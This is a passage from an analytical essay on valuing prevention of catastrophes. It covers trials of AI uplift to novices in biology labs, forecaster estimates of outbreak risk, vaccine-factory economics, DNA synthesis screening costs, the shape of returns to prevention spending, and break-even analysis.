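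In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated how well AI would do on tests. This time both overestimated how much AI would help beginners. The two errors are compatible, because a model can answer hard questions about biology without being much use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. Anyone who had raised their risk estimate in line with test scores would probably have raised it too far.

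The trial also provided calibration questions close to the subject, which are usually missing for catastrophes. Parry and colleagues scored the forecasters on 12 questions about the trial's results and selected the best 15, a group of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts that included no virologists.

### From a trial result to a risk estimate

The forecasters also gave the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

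Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Using only the most accurate forecasters' estimates therefore changed the median about as much as the trial's results did.

Some of the fall may have occurred because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, rather than because of the trial. Their estimates moved closer together, as estimates usually do in a Delphi study.

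Even a fall of 0.1 percentage points can change which safeguards are worth funding. At $10 million per statistical life, 100,000 deaths are also worth $1 trillion, so an outbreak that only just meets the definition costs about that much either way. A safeguard that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth $300 million a year if the risk is 0.3%, and $200 million if it is 0.2%. Under the new, lower estimate, a safeguard costing $250 million a year would no longer be worth its cost, but one costing $50 million still would. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and employs one of the trial's senior authors.

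The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what a repeat of the trial in 2026 would imply. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet-only group, it was 0.7%, and if half succeeded, 1.3%. These three answers lie close to a straight line:

**risk of an outbreak in 2028 = 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate with AI**

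The 0.2% is the risk from sources such as laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, which would remain even if no novice could do the work. On these answers, it makes up two-thirds of the total risk when 5% of novices succeed. The 0.02 covers everything between a novice's success in the laboratory and an outbreak, including how many people would want to cause one. A trial measures only the success rate, so experts must still use their judgement to estimate the other two numbers.

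A line through three medians is crude, but its slope is similar to the one in Righetti's model. In that model, another 10 percentage points of laboratory success among graduates added 0.31 points to the yearly risk. The same increase adds 0.2 points on the line, which uses a larger minimum outbreak size.

The forecasters' answers are not very consistent with each other, though. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. On the line, a success rate of 27% corresponds to a risk of about 0.7%, so learning that the true rate was 5% should have more than halved the estimate, but it fell by only a third.

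Medians can mislead here because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. Forecasters may also have reacted to the ratio between the groups, which was five in the hypothetical trial but only about two in their own predictions. But people who see a series of increasingly alarming results probably also feel that their answers should rise with them. The 0.7% is therefore decent evidence that forecasters consider such a trial relevant to the risk, but much weaker evidence of how far the estimate should move.

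### What the trial leaves out

Random assignment means the two groups differed only by chance in everything except access to AI. The trial therefore gives an unbiased estimate of AI's effect on these tasks, for these people and these models. It provides no evidence on whether anyone would attempt an attack, whether police would stop them, or whether a release would spread.

Several features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. Other features made it harder. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas a determined person could practise for a year. Many used the AI poorly. Two-fifths never gave it a picture to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. METR argues that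 nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

A trial of one step can also miss how effects combine. If AI improved success in the laboratory and in planning by a factor of 1.4 each, it would roughly double the number of people able to do both. A trial of this size could not reliably detect either effect alone.

A trial with novices can't settle how much AI helps people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that skilled and well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

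### Evidence on newer models

A search in early December 2026 found no published repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site has committed to repeating the study, and METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, since four new leading models came out during this one. The best experiment on the subject therefore tested models that are now more than a year old. Most of the newer evidence suggests that current models would help novices more, but it comes from studies that measure something easier or lack a comparison group.

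The most direct evidence comes from the trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a method and a combination of materials that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

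Bad advice from the models was part of the reason, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore show a larger effect even if novices' manual skills are no better. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one, but they made those predictions before this analysis came out.

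Findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute support the same conclusion. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That is worrying, but an analyst would also need to know how many would have succeeded without it.

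AI helps much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 novices, those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. A causal model that applied this factor of four to laboratory work would greatly overstate the effect found in the 2025 trial.

Trials of written attack plans have had less consistent results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether an Amazon model improved plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some participants used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI, and the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological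 weapons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial with novices that found no statistically significant effect, and describes laboratory trials for more capable models as being at an early stage.

Developers also make overall judgements about their own models. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held both views with some uncertainty. These are informed opinions from people who have tested a much newer model, but they don't include a success rate to put into a formula.

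Until someone repeats the trial, an analyst has to average over its possible results. An analyst might think there is a one-in-four chance that 25% of novices would now succeed with AI, and otherwise expect 5% to succeed. The forecasters estimated a risk of 0.7% in the first case and 0.3% in the second, so the weighted average is 0.4%, twice the median they gave after seeing the 2025 result.

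## How much risk a dollar of prevention removes

Analysts have better evidence about how likely catastrophes are than about how much prevention achieves. Asteroid surveys are an exception, because astronomers can simulate what a new telescope would find. For pandemics and AI, an estimate of risk reduction per dollar usually comes from a model of one preventive measure, experts' opinions, or a formula chosen because it seemed reasonable.

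### Average, marginal and counterfactual effects

A programme's average effect is the total risk it removes divided by its total cost. Its marginal effect is the risk that the next dollar would remove, which is what matters when governments decide whether to expand the programme. The marginal effect is usually smaller than the average because governments tend to fund the most useful things first.

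Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated what the world would gain from three sizes of programme to build vaccine factories before the next pandemic. The gains in the table are net of all costs.

| Spent at the start | Net gain | Average gain per starting dollar | Gain per dollar added since the row above |
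|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $303 billion | $10.10 | $10.10 |
| $60 billion | $504 billion | $8.40 | $6.70 |
| $113 billion | $705 billion | $6.20 | $3.80 |

The last $53 billion is still well worth spending, since it gains $201 billion in the model. But applying the average gain per dollar for the whole $60 billion programme would put that gain at $445 billion, more than twice as much.

A programme's effect should also be measured against what would have happened without it. This difference is called its counterfactual effect. If no government prepared, companies would still rush to build vaccine factories once a pandemic began. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that this late vaccination campaign would be worth $231 billion after costs, compared with $735 billion with $60 billion of preparation. The programme therefore adds $504 billion, and crediting it with the whole $735 billion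 would overstate its effect by nearly half.

The same correction applies to money. If a government pays for something that a foundation would have funded anyway, the government's real effect is whatever the foundation does with the money it saves.

### Faster influenza vaccines

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation* (2019) estimates how much Americans would gain from faster vaccine production. Manufacturers grew most influenza vaccine in chicken eggs, which took about 24 weeks, while newer methods could take about eight.

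The council estimated a 4% annual chance of an influenza pandemic from the four that occurred in the previous hundred years, though a count of four is consistent with anything from about 1% to 10%. It then averaged four scenarios, with between 54,000 and 538,000 American deaths, treating them as equally likely. The average pandemic cost $1.81 trillion, mostly from the value of the lives lost. A vaccine ready at the outset would save $730 billion of this. At a 4% annual chance, the expected benefit is $29 billion a year, or about $90 per American.

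The $730 billion is the benefit of a fast vaccine over no vaccine if health agencies spot the virus early, so it includes whatever the slow vaccine would have achieved. The report estimates that each week of delay costs $41 billion for the first 12 weeks and $20 billion for the next 12, which allows a rough correction. If agencies spot the virus early, faster production brings the vaccine forward from week 16 to week 0, which is worth about $570 billion. If they spot it late, the vaccine arrives in week 8 instead of week 24, which is worth about $400 billion. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected benefit is about $20 billion a year, a third less than the council's figure.

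Some of the council's inputs are measurements, such as the effectiveness of the 2009 pandemic vaccine, which was 62% for people under 65 and 43% for older people. Other inputs are much more optimistic than past experience supports. The council assumed that 80% of Americans would get vaccinated, compared with 27% in 2009. It also assumed that clinics could give 30 million doses a week, a figure from a study that called it "an untested assumption".

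The report compares the $90 per American with the price of a dose, which was $18 to $20 for egg-based vaccine and $23 to $53 for the newer kinds, and concludes that the newer kinds are worth buying. It does not estimate the cost of a programme, but a rough calculation supports its conclusion. About 45% of Americans get a flu vaccine in a normal year, and giving all of them the most expensive kind would cost about $5 billion more a year, a quarter of the corrected benefit. However, nobody has shown that these purchases would create enough capacity to vaccinate the whole country in a pandemic. If they created only a fifth of that capacity, the pandemic benefit alone might not cover the cost.

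The purchase might still be worthwhile, because the most expensive vaccine could also work better in ordinary flu seasons. The council estimates that benefit at $8.9 billion a year, based on one encouraging trial. If the trial's result is correct, the policy pays for itself even if no pandemic comes. This benefit is useful to an analyst because it doesn't depend on either of the uncertain probabilities.

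### Vaccine factories built in advance

Glennerster and colleagues' main programme costs $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. It is meant to let the world vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than it could without preparing. The table shows where the main inputs come from.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic at least as intense as Covid-19 | about 1% | Epidemics since 1600, with the arrival rate of the last 20 years of data |
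| Intensity of the worst possible pandemic | 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year | Highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza |
| Lost economic output | rises with intensity | Curve through five past epidemics |
| Cost of capacity | $1.50 or $3 per yearly course | News reports and interviews with industry experts |
| Capacity available without preparation | 4.5 billion courses a year | Assumption |
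| Chance that at least one vaccine works | 80% | Earlier model of Covid-19 vaccines |
| Share of the remaining harm that vaccines could prevent | 50% | Earlier model of Covid-19 vaccines |

The epidemic data come from Marani and colleagues, whose original study estimated the probability of a pandemic like Covid-19 at 1.7% a year. The inputs in the last three rows, which determine what the programme achieves, have the weakest basis.

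The programme's extra cost is only $35 billion in present value, because factory owners can rent out the capacity between pandemics and governments save $32 billion on emergency construction when one arrives. The extra benefits are $539 billion, about 15 times the extra cost. Without any vaccine, the expected loss from the next serious pandemic is $8.4 trillion, so the programme removes about 6% of it.

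In both vaccine studies, faster vaccination reduces the share of people killed in a pandemic rather than the probability of one, and these are separate terms in the benefit formula. Cutting every pandemic's death toll by 6% reduces expected deaths by as much as preventing 6% of pandemics. The distinction does matter if the analyst defines a catastrophe by a minimum death toll. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, a pandemic still counts as a catastrophe when faster vaccination lowers its toll from 30 million to 28 million.

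The programme would still be worthwhile despite a large error in any single input. It would pass the test unless pandemics were 20 times rarer than in the model, or vaccines could prevent only 3% of the remaining harm instead of 50%. But these figures come from changing one input at a time. The benefit depends on the product of the two, so the programme would also not be worthwhile if the estimates of pandemic frequency and vaccine effectiveness were both about five times too high. Uncertainty about the severity of pandemics mostly strengthens the case for the programme. Removing the cap on pandemic severity raises the net gain from $504 billion to about $1.3 trillion.

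No government has yet run such a programme through a pandemic, and the nearest real example is discouraging. The manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions was contracted to keep capacity in reserve, but contamination prevented it from supplying Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine as planned. Glennerster and colleagues suggest using reserve factories to make other vaccines in normal times, to reveal faults before a pandemic.

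### What experts expect from safeguards

Nobody can model safeguards against AI-assisted bioterrorism this way, because there is no comparable experience to take the inputs from. The main evidence is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey that asked 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, under various assumptions.

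| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do so, but both safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the two safeguards. The first requires AI companies to keep their leading models proprietary, so that nobody can download and modify them, and to stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. In the second, major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA to check each customer and order.

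The experts gave the 0.4% for the scenario that starts at 1.25%, so the safeguards would remove 0.85pp of risk. That would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth $8.5 billion if every death is valued at $10 million. The survey's abstract gives the 1.5% and then the 0.4%, so readers could mistake the reduction for 1.1pp. That mistake would raise the estimate to at least 1,100 expected deaths a year, worth $11 billion.

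The survey estimates how much the safeguards would reduce risk but not what they would cost, so it can't by itself give risk reduction per dollar. The $8.5 billion is the most they could cost each year and still pass a benefit-cost test if every epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people. An average toll of a million would raise that limit to $85 billion. Other reasonable choices would lower the $8.5 billion, to $1.1 billion at the worldwide VSL of $1.3 million that Glennerster and colleagues use, or to $340 million if the analysis counts only American lives and Americans suffer 4% of the deaths.

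The $8.5 billion ceiling also assumes that AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. An analyst who sees a one-in-ten chance that AI will enable half of non-experts by 2028 would lower the ceiling to $850 million, plus the value of the safeguards if AI is less capable.

Estimates that depend on a hypothetical condition may be unreliable. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which OpenAI's o3 model had done by April 2025. But the forecasters who later predicted the results of the laboratory trial gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event. They were a different group, so this isn't a direct test, but the experts may have overreacted to both the imagined AI capabilities and the imagined safeguards.

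### The price of DNA screening

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates the cost of one of these safeguards, comparing three policies with current practice over ten years.

| Policy | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening across the EU | €4.6 billion |

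Mandatory screening returns €6 for every €1 it costs, with implied costs of about €0.9 billion a year and implied benefits of about €5.5 billion. The costs include legitimate research that screening delays or drives out of the EU. The cost estimate is probably too high, since the model uses €100 for investigating each suspicious order and some companies say a customer check costs about $20. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) likewise describes screening software as fairly cheap and the skilled staff who review its warnings as the larger expense.

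The benefits are harder to check. They depend on how often someone would try to misuse synthetic DNA and how often screening would stop those attempts. RAND warns that the results are sensitive to its assumptions about effectiveness and compliance. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the study, according to RAND.

Comparing each policy with current practice matters here because many synthesis companies already screen orders. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* notes that in 2009 synthesis companies formed a consortium for voluntary safeguards.

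The three policies also show that returns can rise with scale. Suppose an attacker tries three suppliers, chosen at random from a large number, and suppliers who screen always refuse the order. If half the suppliers screen, all three refuse only 12.5% of the time. If 90% screen, this rises to 73%, and if every supplier screens, the attack always fails. The first half of the suppliers to screen therefore provides only an eighth of the protection. An analyst who judged screening by a small voluntary scheme would greatly underestimate what a universal one could do.

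### Two curves through one point

When analysts have no model of a specific measure, they have to assume how spending affects risk. Some assume a single figure for a whole programme, as Shulman and Thornley do when they assume a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Others assume a curve, often exponential or logarithmic. In the economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk, an effectiveness parameter governs the curve.

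On an exponential curve, every dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains:

**risk removed = B × (1 − e^(−kx))**

B is the baseline probability, x is spending and k measures how effective the spending is. The first dollar reduces the probability by B × k, and each later dollar reduces it by a little less. If k is low enough, even the first dollar may not be worth spending.

On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk:

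**risk removed = c × ln(x/x₀)**

Here x₀ is the spending at which prevention starts to work, and c sets the size of the effect. Once x has been spent, the next dollar reduces risk by c/x, so its effect is very large when little has been spent and falls quickly as spending grows. If x₀ is close to zero, some spending is always worthwhile.

The choice of curve can matter more than anything an analyst is likely to learn about a programme's total effect. In the first section's hypothetical country, a $50 billion programme cuts a 0.5% risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $100 billion. Both curves in the next table give that reduction at $50 billion, but the logarithmic one assumes that the first $5 billion removes no risk.

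| Total spending | Risk removed, exponential | Risk removed, logarithmic | Benefit of next dollar, exponential | Benefit of next dollar, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.010pp | 0.015pp | $2.06 | $4.34 |
| $50 billion | 0.050pp | 0.050pp | $1.90 | $0.87 |
| $100 billion | 0.095pp | 0.065pp | $1.71 | $0.43 |
| $500 billion | 0.326pp | 0.100pp | $0.73 | $0.09 |

At $50 billion, the benefit-cost ratio is 2 on either curve, so even a perfect measurement of what that spending achieved could not show which curve is correct. The country should keep spending up to about $350 billion if the exponential curve is right, but should have stopped at about $43 billion if the logarithmic curve is right.

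### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the best-known argument for logarithmic returns in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It is about problems that need solving only once, such as how to build an efficient fusion reactor, and that nobody knows the cost of solving even to within a factor of ten.

The argument starts by assuming that a problem is solved as soon as total spending reaches some threshold, and not before. Nobody knows the threshold. If people are uncertain enough about it, no tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, should get more than about 30% of the probability. Their beliefs should also be fairly smooth, since they have no reason to expect a threshold of $40 billion much more than one of $30 billion. Drawn on a logarithmic scale, these beliefs form a wide, gentle hump, which is roughly flat over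 any short stretch. Treating it as exactly flat between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y gives

**chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)**

Every doubling of total spending then adds the same chance of success. For example, if the solution could cost anything from $1 billion to $10 trillion, each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points, so spending $10 billion gives a 25% chance of success and spending $100 billion gives a 50% chance.

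Failure so far is also evidence that the problem is hard. After z has been spent without success, the chance that one more unit of money solves the problem is

**1 / (z × ln(y/z))**

In the example, another $10 billion has a 10% chance of success if $10 billion has already failed, and a 2% chance if $100 billion has. This decline is the reasoning behind the common advice to fund neglected problems. The z in the formula includes everyone's spending, so even a small government programme has a low chance of success per dollar if others have already spent heavily in the field.

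The argument applies much better to prevention whose cost is highly uncertain. Finding a universal influenza vaccine, or a way to make advanced AI reliably do what its designers intend, could plausibly cost ten times more or less than anyone expects. The cost of filling a warehouse with masks is far more predictable, because twice the money buys about twice as many masks. Cotton-Barratt accepts that returns stop being logarithmic if part of the task has a large known cost, or if there is a slow method that is certain to work. The formula also assumes that a solution exists, so if there is a 50% chance that one does, the value of working on the problem is half as large.

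Even for a suitable problem, the formula gives the chance of solving it, but a benefit-cost analysis needs the reduction in risk. The two are proportional if a solution removes a fixed amount of risk and nobody else would have found it. Often somebody else would have found it later. If a solution removes 0.01 percentage points of risk a year and public money brings it forward by three years, the money removes 0.03 percentage points in total, however long people use the solution.

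The returns to spending on vaccine factories look nearly logarithmic over part of the range. Increasing spending from $30 billion to $60 billion adds $201 billion to the net gain, and increasing it from $60 billion to $113 billion, slightly less than a doubling, adds another $201 billion. The model's structure produces this pattern, so it isn't independent evidence for a logarithmic curve.

### Overlapping measures

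The effect of a measure also depends on which others are already in place. In the survey, AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, an increase of 0.95pp, and the two safeguards together remove 0.85pp of this. The median estimates don't show how much each would remove. If each removed the same share of the excess risk that remained when it was added, that share would be 68%, so whichever safeguard came first would remove 0.64pp and the other only 0.21pp.

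At $10 million per death and the minimum toll of 100,000 deaths, the first safeguard is worth $6.4 billion a year and the second $2.1 billion. If DNA screening in all major economies cost $4 billion a year, about four times RAND's figure for the EU, it would pass a benefit-cost test as the first safeguard but fail as the second. Separate studies each assume that their own measure comes first, so adding their results would give $12.8 billion a year for two safeguards that are together worth $8.5 billion.

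Glennerster and colleagues use a single number to account for overlap, the share of the harm in their model that vaccines could prevent. They assume it is half, partly because better treatments or contact tracing might prevent some of the harm anyway. If it is 30%, the programme's net gain falls from $504 billion to $288 billion.

Measures can also make each other more effective, so an analyst who tests one alone might reject it even though it would be valuable in combination with another. For example, earlier detection of outbreaks and factories ready to make a vaccine are each worth more when the other is in place. In the Council of Economic Advisers' model, a vaccine that was 30% more effective would prevent almost no additional infections in three of the four scenarios if it still took 24 weeks to make, because it would arrive too late. With eight-week production, the same improvement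 would raise the benefit from $730 billion to $953 billion per pandemic.

### Offsetting behaviour

People may respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. If new equipment makes each experiment with a dangerous virus 20% less likely to cause an outbreak, and laboratories respond by doing 25% more experiments, the total risk stays the same, even though a trial that measured accidents per experiment would show a reduction.

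Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others will bear part of the loss. Glennerster and colleagues consider whether an international scheme that sends the most vaccine to the countries with the most cases might tempt governments to relax other controls. They think the effect would be small, because a pandemic does great damage even to countries that have vaccines. This seems right for a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, though they offer no data.

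Attackers deliberately offset safeguards, like the terrorists in the earlier example who switch to an undefended building. RAND allows for this by assuming that some would keep trying to evade screening, including through suppliers outside the EU. Legitimate customers might also move their business abroad. The EU would then lose research without removing the corresponding risk, but RAND finds that mandatory screening would become a net loss only if far more research left than it expects.

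Responses in other countries can also add to a programme's effect. RAND estimates that the net benefits would rise by about half if more countries adopted screening. A country that builds its own vaccine factories competes less for supplies during a pandemic, which leaves more for other countries. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion by preparing alone, not counting these benefits to others.

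### Spending that raises the risk

Some spending that aims to prevent catastrophes could make them more likely. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to design vaccines might let one escape, or publish a method that an attacker could use. The risk reduction per dollar is then the risk each dollar removes minus the risk it adds. Both amounts are uncertain, and the difference can be negative.

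*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) asks whether such dangers could outweigh the benefits of science as a whole. It uses forecasts of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts expected the yearly risk from engineered pathogens to nearly double between 2023–2030 and 2030–2050, an increase of 0.17 percentage points, and the risk from natural pathogens to rise by only 0.07 points. Superforecasters also expected the engineered risk to rise, and both groups expected it to fall after 2050.

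One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so an increase of 0.17 percentage points means at least 136,000 more expected deaths a year. The forecasts don't show how much of this increase any particular research would cause. But if research meant to prevent pandemics caused one-hundredth of it, that research would add about 1,400 expected deaths a year, more than the 850 that the biorisk survey implies both safeguards would avert. The two surveys use different definitions, so this comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

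A programme like this can increase overall risk even if its intended effect is real. Suppose a $1 billion project to collect and study animal viruses lowers the natural risk by 0.002pp and raises the risk from accidents and misuse by 0.001pp. The net reduction is 0.001pp, half of what an evaluation of its vaccines alone would show. If the added risk is instead 0.003pp, which is well within the uncertainty of any estimate in this field, the project makes a pandemic more likely, and doubling its budget would probably raise the risk further.

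## Choosing when the probabilities are contested

Analysts who can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is, or on how much a programme would reduce the risk, can work out how effective the programme would have to be to justify its cost. They can also look for policies that perform acceptably under many assumptions, or plan for the worst case. None of these methods avoids probability altogether, but some replace a hard question about probability with an easier one.

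### Break-even analysis

Let L be the value of everything lost if the catastrophe happens, which is the number of deaths times the VSL, discounted if necessary. A programme that costs C breaks even when the absolute risk reduction times L equals C. The absolute reduction is the baseline B times the relative reduction r, so the condition is

**B × r = C / L**

If analysts agree on the baseline, the required relative reduction is C / (B × L), the cost divided by the value of removing the whole risk. In the hypothetical country from the first section, the catastrophe would kill 20 million people, so L is $200 trillion at a VSL of $10 million. With a baseline of 0.5%, removing the whole risk is worth $1 trillion, so the $50 billion programme has to remove 5% of the risk to break even.

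If the baseline is unknown too, there is a curve of pairs that break even.

| Baseline per decade | Relative reduction needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | impossible |
| 0.025% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% |

From the second row down, the numbers in each pair multiply to 0.025 percentage points. If the baseline is below 0.025%, the programme can't cover its cost even if it eliminates the risk.

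Break-even analysis is enough to decide when every credible pair lies on the same side of the curve. Suppose everyone in a dispute puts the baseline between 0.1% and 1% and the relative reduction between 1% and 10%. The absolute reduction is then between 0.001pp and 0.1pp, which is worth between $2 billion and $200 billion. They should all accept the programme if it costs less than $2 billion and reject it if it costs more than $200 billion. If it costs $50 billion, credible pairs lie on both sides of the curve, so break-even analysis isn't enough to decide.

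### What a threshold can settle

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) is the best-known defence of the method. From 2009 to 2012, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He advises agencies to look for a lower or upper bound on the benefits, or to compare them with something that already has a value, such as a statistical life. If neither is possible, an agency can state the assumptions under which its rule would pass a benefit-cost test. Others can then challenge those assumptions, and the agency can check them as evidence arrives.

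The method's results are easier to judge when the agency has an estimate of the baseline. The US Justice Department calculated that its rule against prison rape, costing $468.5 million a year, would break even if it prevented 1,671 cases annually, less than 1% of the total. Because the department had estimated the total, readers only had to judge whether a 1% reduction was plausible (though Sunstein thinks it should have explained why it expected at least that much). The Department of Homeland Security calculated that its proposed limits on sales of ammonium nitrate, an explosive fertiliser, would break even if they prevented one attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing every 14.1 years. To judge that figure, readers need to know how often such attacks would otherwise happen and how many the limits would stop.

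Critics object that a threshold is useless unless someone can tell whether the true value exceeds it. Sunstein accepts that this objection has considerable force, and he tests the method on a case where it nearly fails. A financial rule would cost between $300 million and $5 billion, and the meltdown it is meant to prevent would cost between $150 billion and $51 trillion. To break even, the rule would have to reduce the probability of a meltdown by between 0.0006pp and 3.3pp. These bounds differ by a factor of more than 5,000, even before estimating how much the rule would reduce the risk. Sunstein still rejects a general presumption against acting, because people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds. He allows that regulators may occasionally have no better option than to pick arbitrarily.

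In *Breaking Bad*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that agencies can set reliable bounds when they can't make a reliable estimate. Their bounds may leave out the unlikely but disastrous outcomes, which often matter most. If the hypothetical programme has an 80% chance of removing 0.01pp of risk and a 20% chance of removing 0.2pp, it will probably fall short of the 0.025pp threshold. But the average reduction is 0.048pp, so the expected benefit is nearly twice the cost. An analyst who asked only whether it would probably pass the threshold would wrongly reject it.

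Farber also points out that a threshold gives a yes-or-no answer. An easy pass may mean that a policy is too weak. Some commentators asked the Justice Department for tougher prison standards because the proposed ones passed so easily, but the department refused. Farber adds that nobody has shown that break-even analysis improves decisions. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the method unless it diverts effort from measuring the benefits. That seems right when the benefits can be measured.

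### Counter-terrorism spending

By 2009, American governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than in 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied break-even analysis to this increase in *Terror, Security, and Money*. They assumed that older security measures and greater public vigilance removed 50% of the risk from terrorism, and that the new spending removed another 45%. The break-even number of attacks per year is $75 billion divided by 45% of the loss from one attack.

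The 45% appears to be a mistake. Mueller and Stewart define the attack rate as the rate without the new spending but with the older measures, which would already have halved the risk. The new spending would remove 45 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 90% of the remaining risk, so the thresholds should be half as high.

| Attack | Loss | Break-even rate at 45% | Break-even rate at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
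| Small bombing, like the attempt in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 833 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 17 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | one every 14 months | one every 2.4 years |
| Nuclear bomb in New York | $5 trillion | one every 30 years | one every 60 years |

For ordinary attacks, the correction doesn't change the conclusion. Islamist extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001. Even if the toll would have been ten times as high without the new American spending, the 1,800 to 2,700 lives saved each year would be worth only $18 billion to $27 billion at a VSL of $10 million. That is well below the $75 billion cost, so the comparison doesn't require a precise probability.

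The nuclear case is harder, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the yearly risk would be above or below 1 in 60. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who thinks it is above should spend the money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism. That is a good answer, but the table considers one kind of attack at a time, while the benefits of preventing different kinds add up. Rates of one attack like that of 2001 every five years and one nuclear bomb every century are both below their corrected thresholds, but preventing 90% of both would be worth $81 billion a year.

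### Inferring a probability from a budget

Richard Posner, a US federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks in 2004, used the same equation to find the probability that a budget implies. The magazine Reason reports his example of a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. He valued the deaths at $700 trillion and the pain and suffering at $300 trillion, for a total loss of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such attacks. Dividing this by the loss gives an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought the true probability was much higher, which would suggest the government was spending too little.

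This calculation assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the implied probability is 1 in 50,000. The calculation also assumes that Congress set the budget by weighing the benefit against the cost, but budgets are rarely set that way. The result is therefore not evidence of how likely an attack is, though it can expose an inconsistency. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year should expect the research to pay for itself if it removes just 0.2% of that risk. That doesn't settle whether to spend more, because the next $2 billion might achieve much less.

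### Policies that do acceptably in many models

Decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*. RAND researchers developed one leading candidate, robust decision making, in which analysts run each policy through many models to find the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the policy or look for another that performs acceptably in most of the models.

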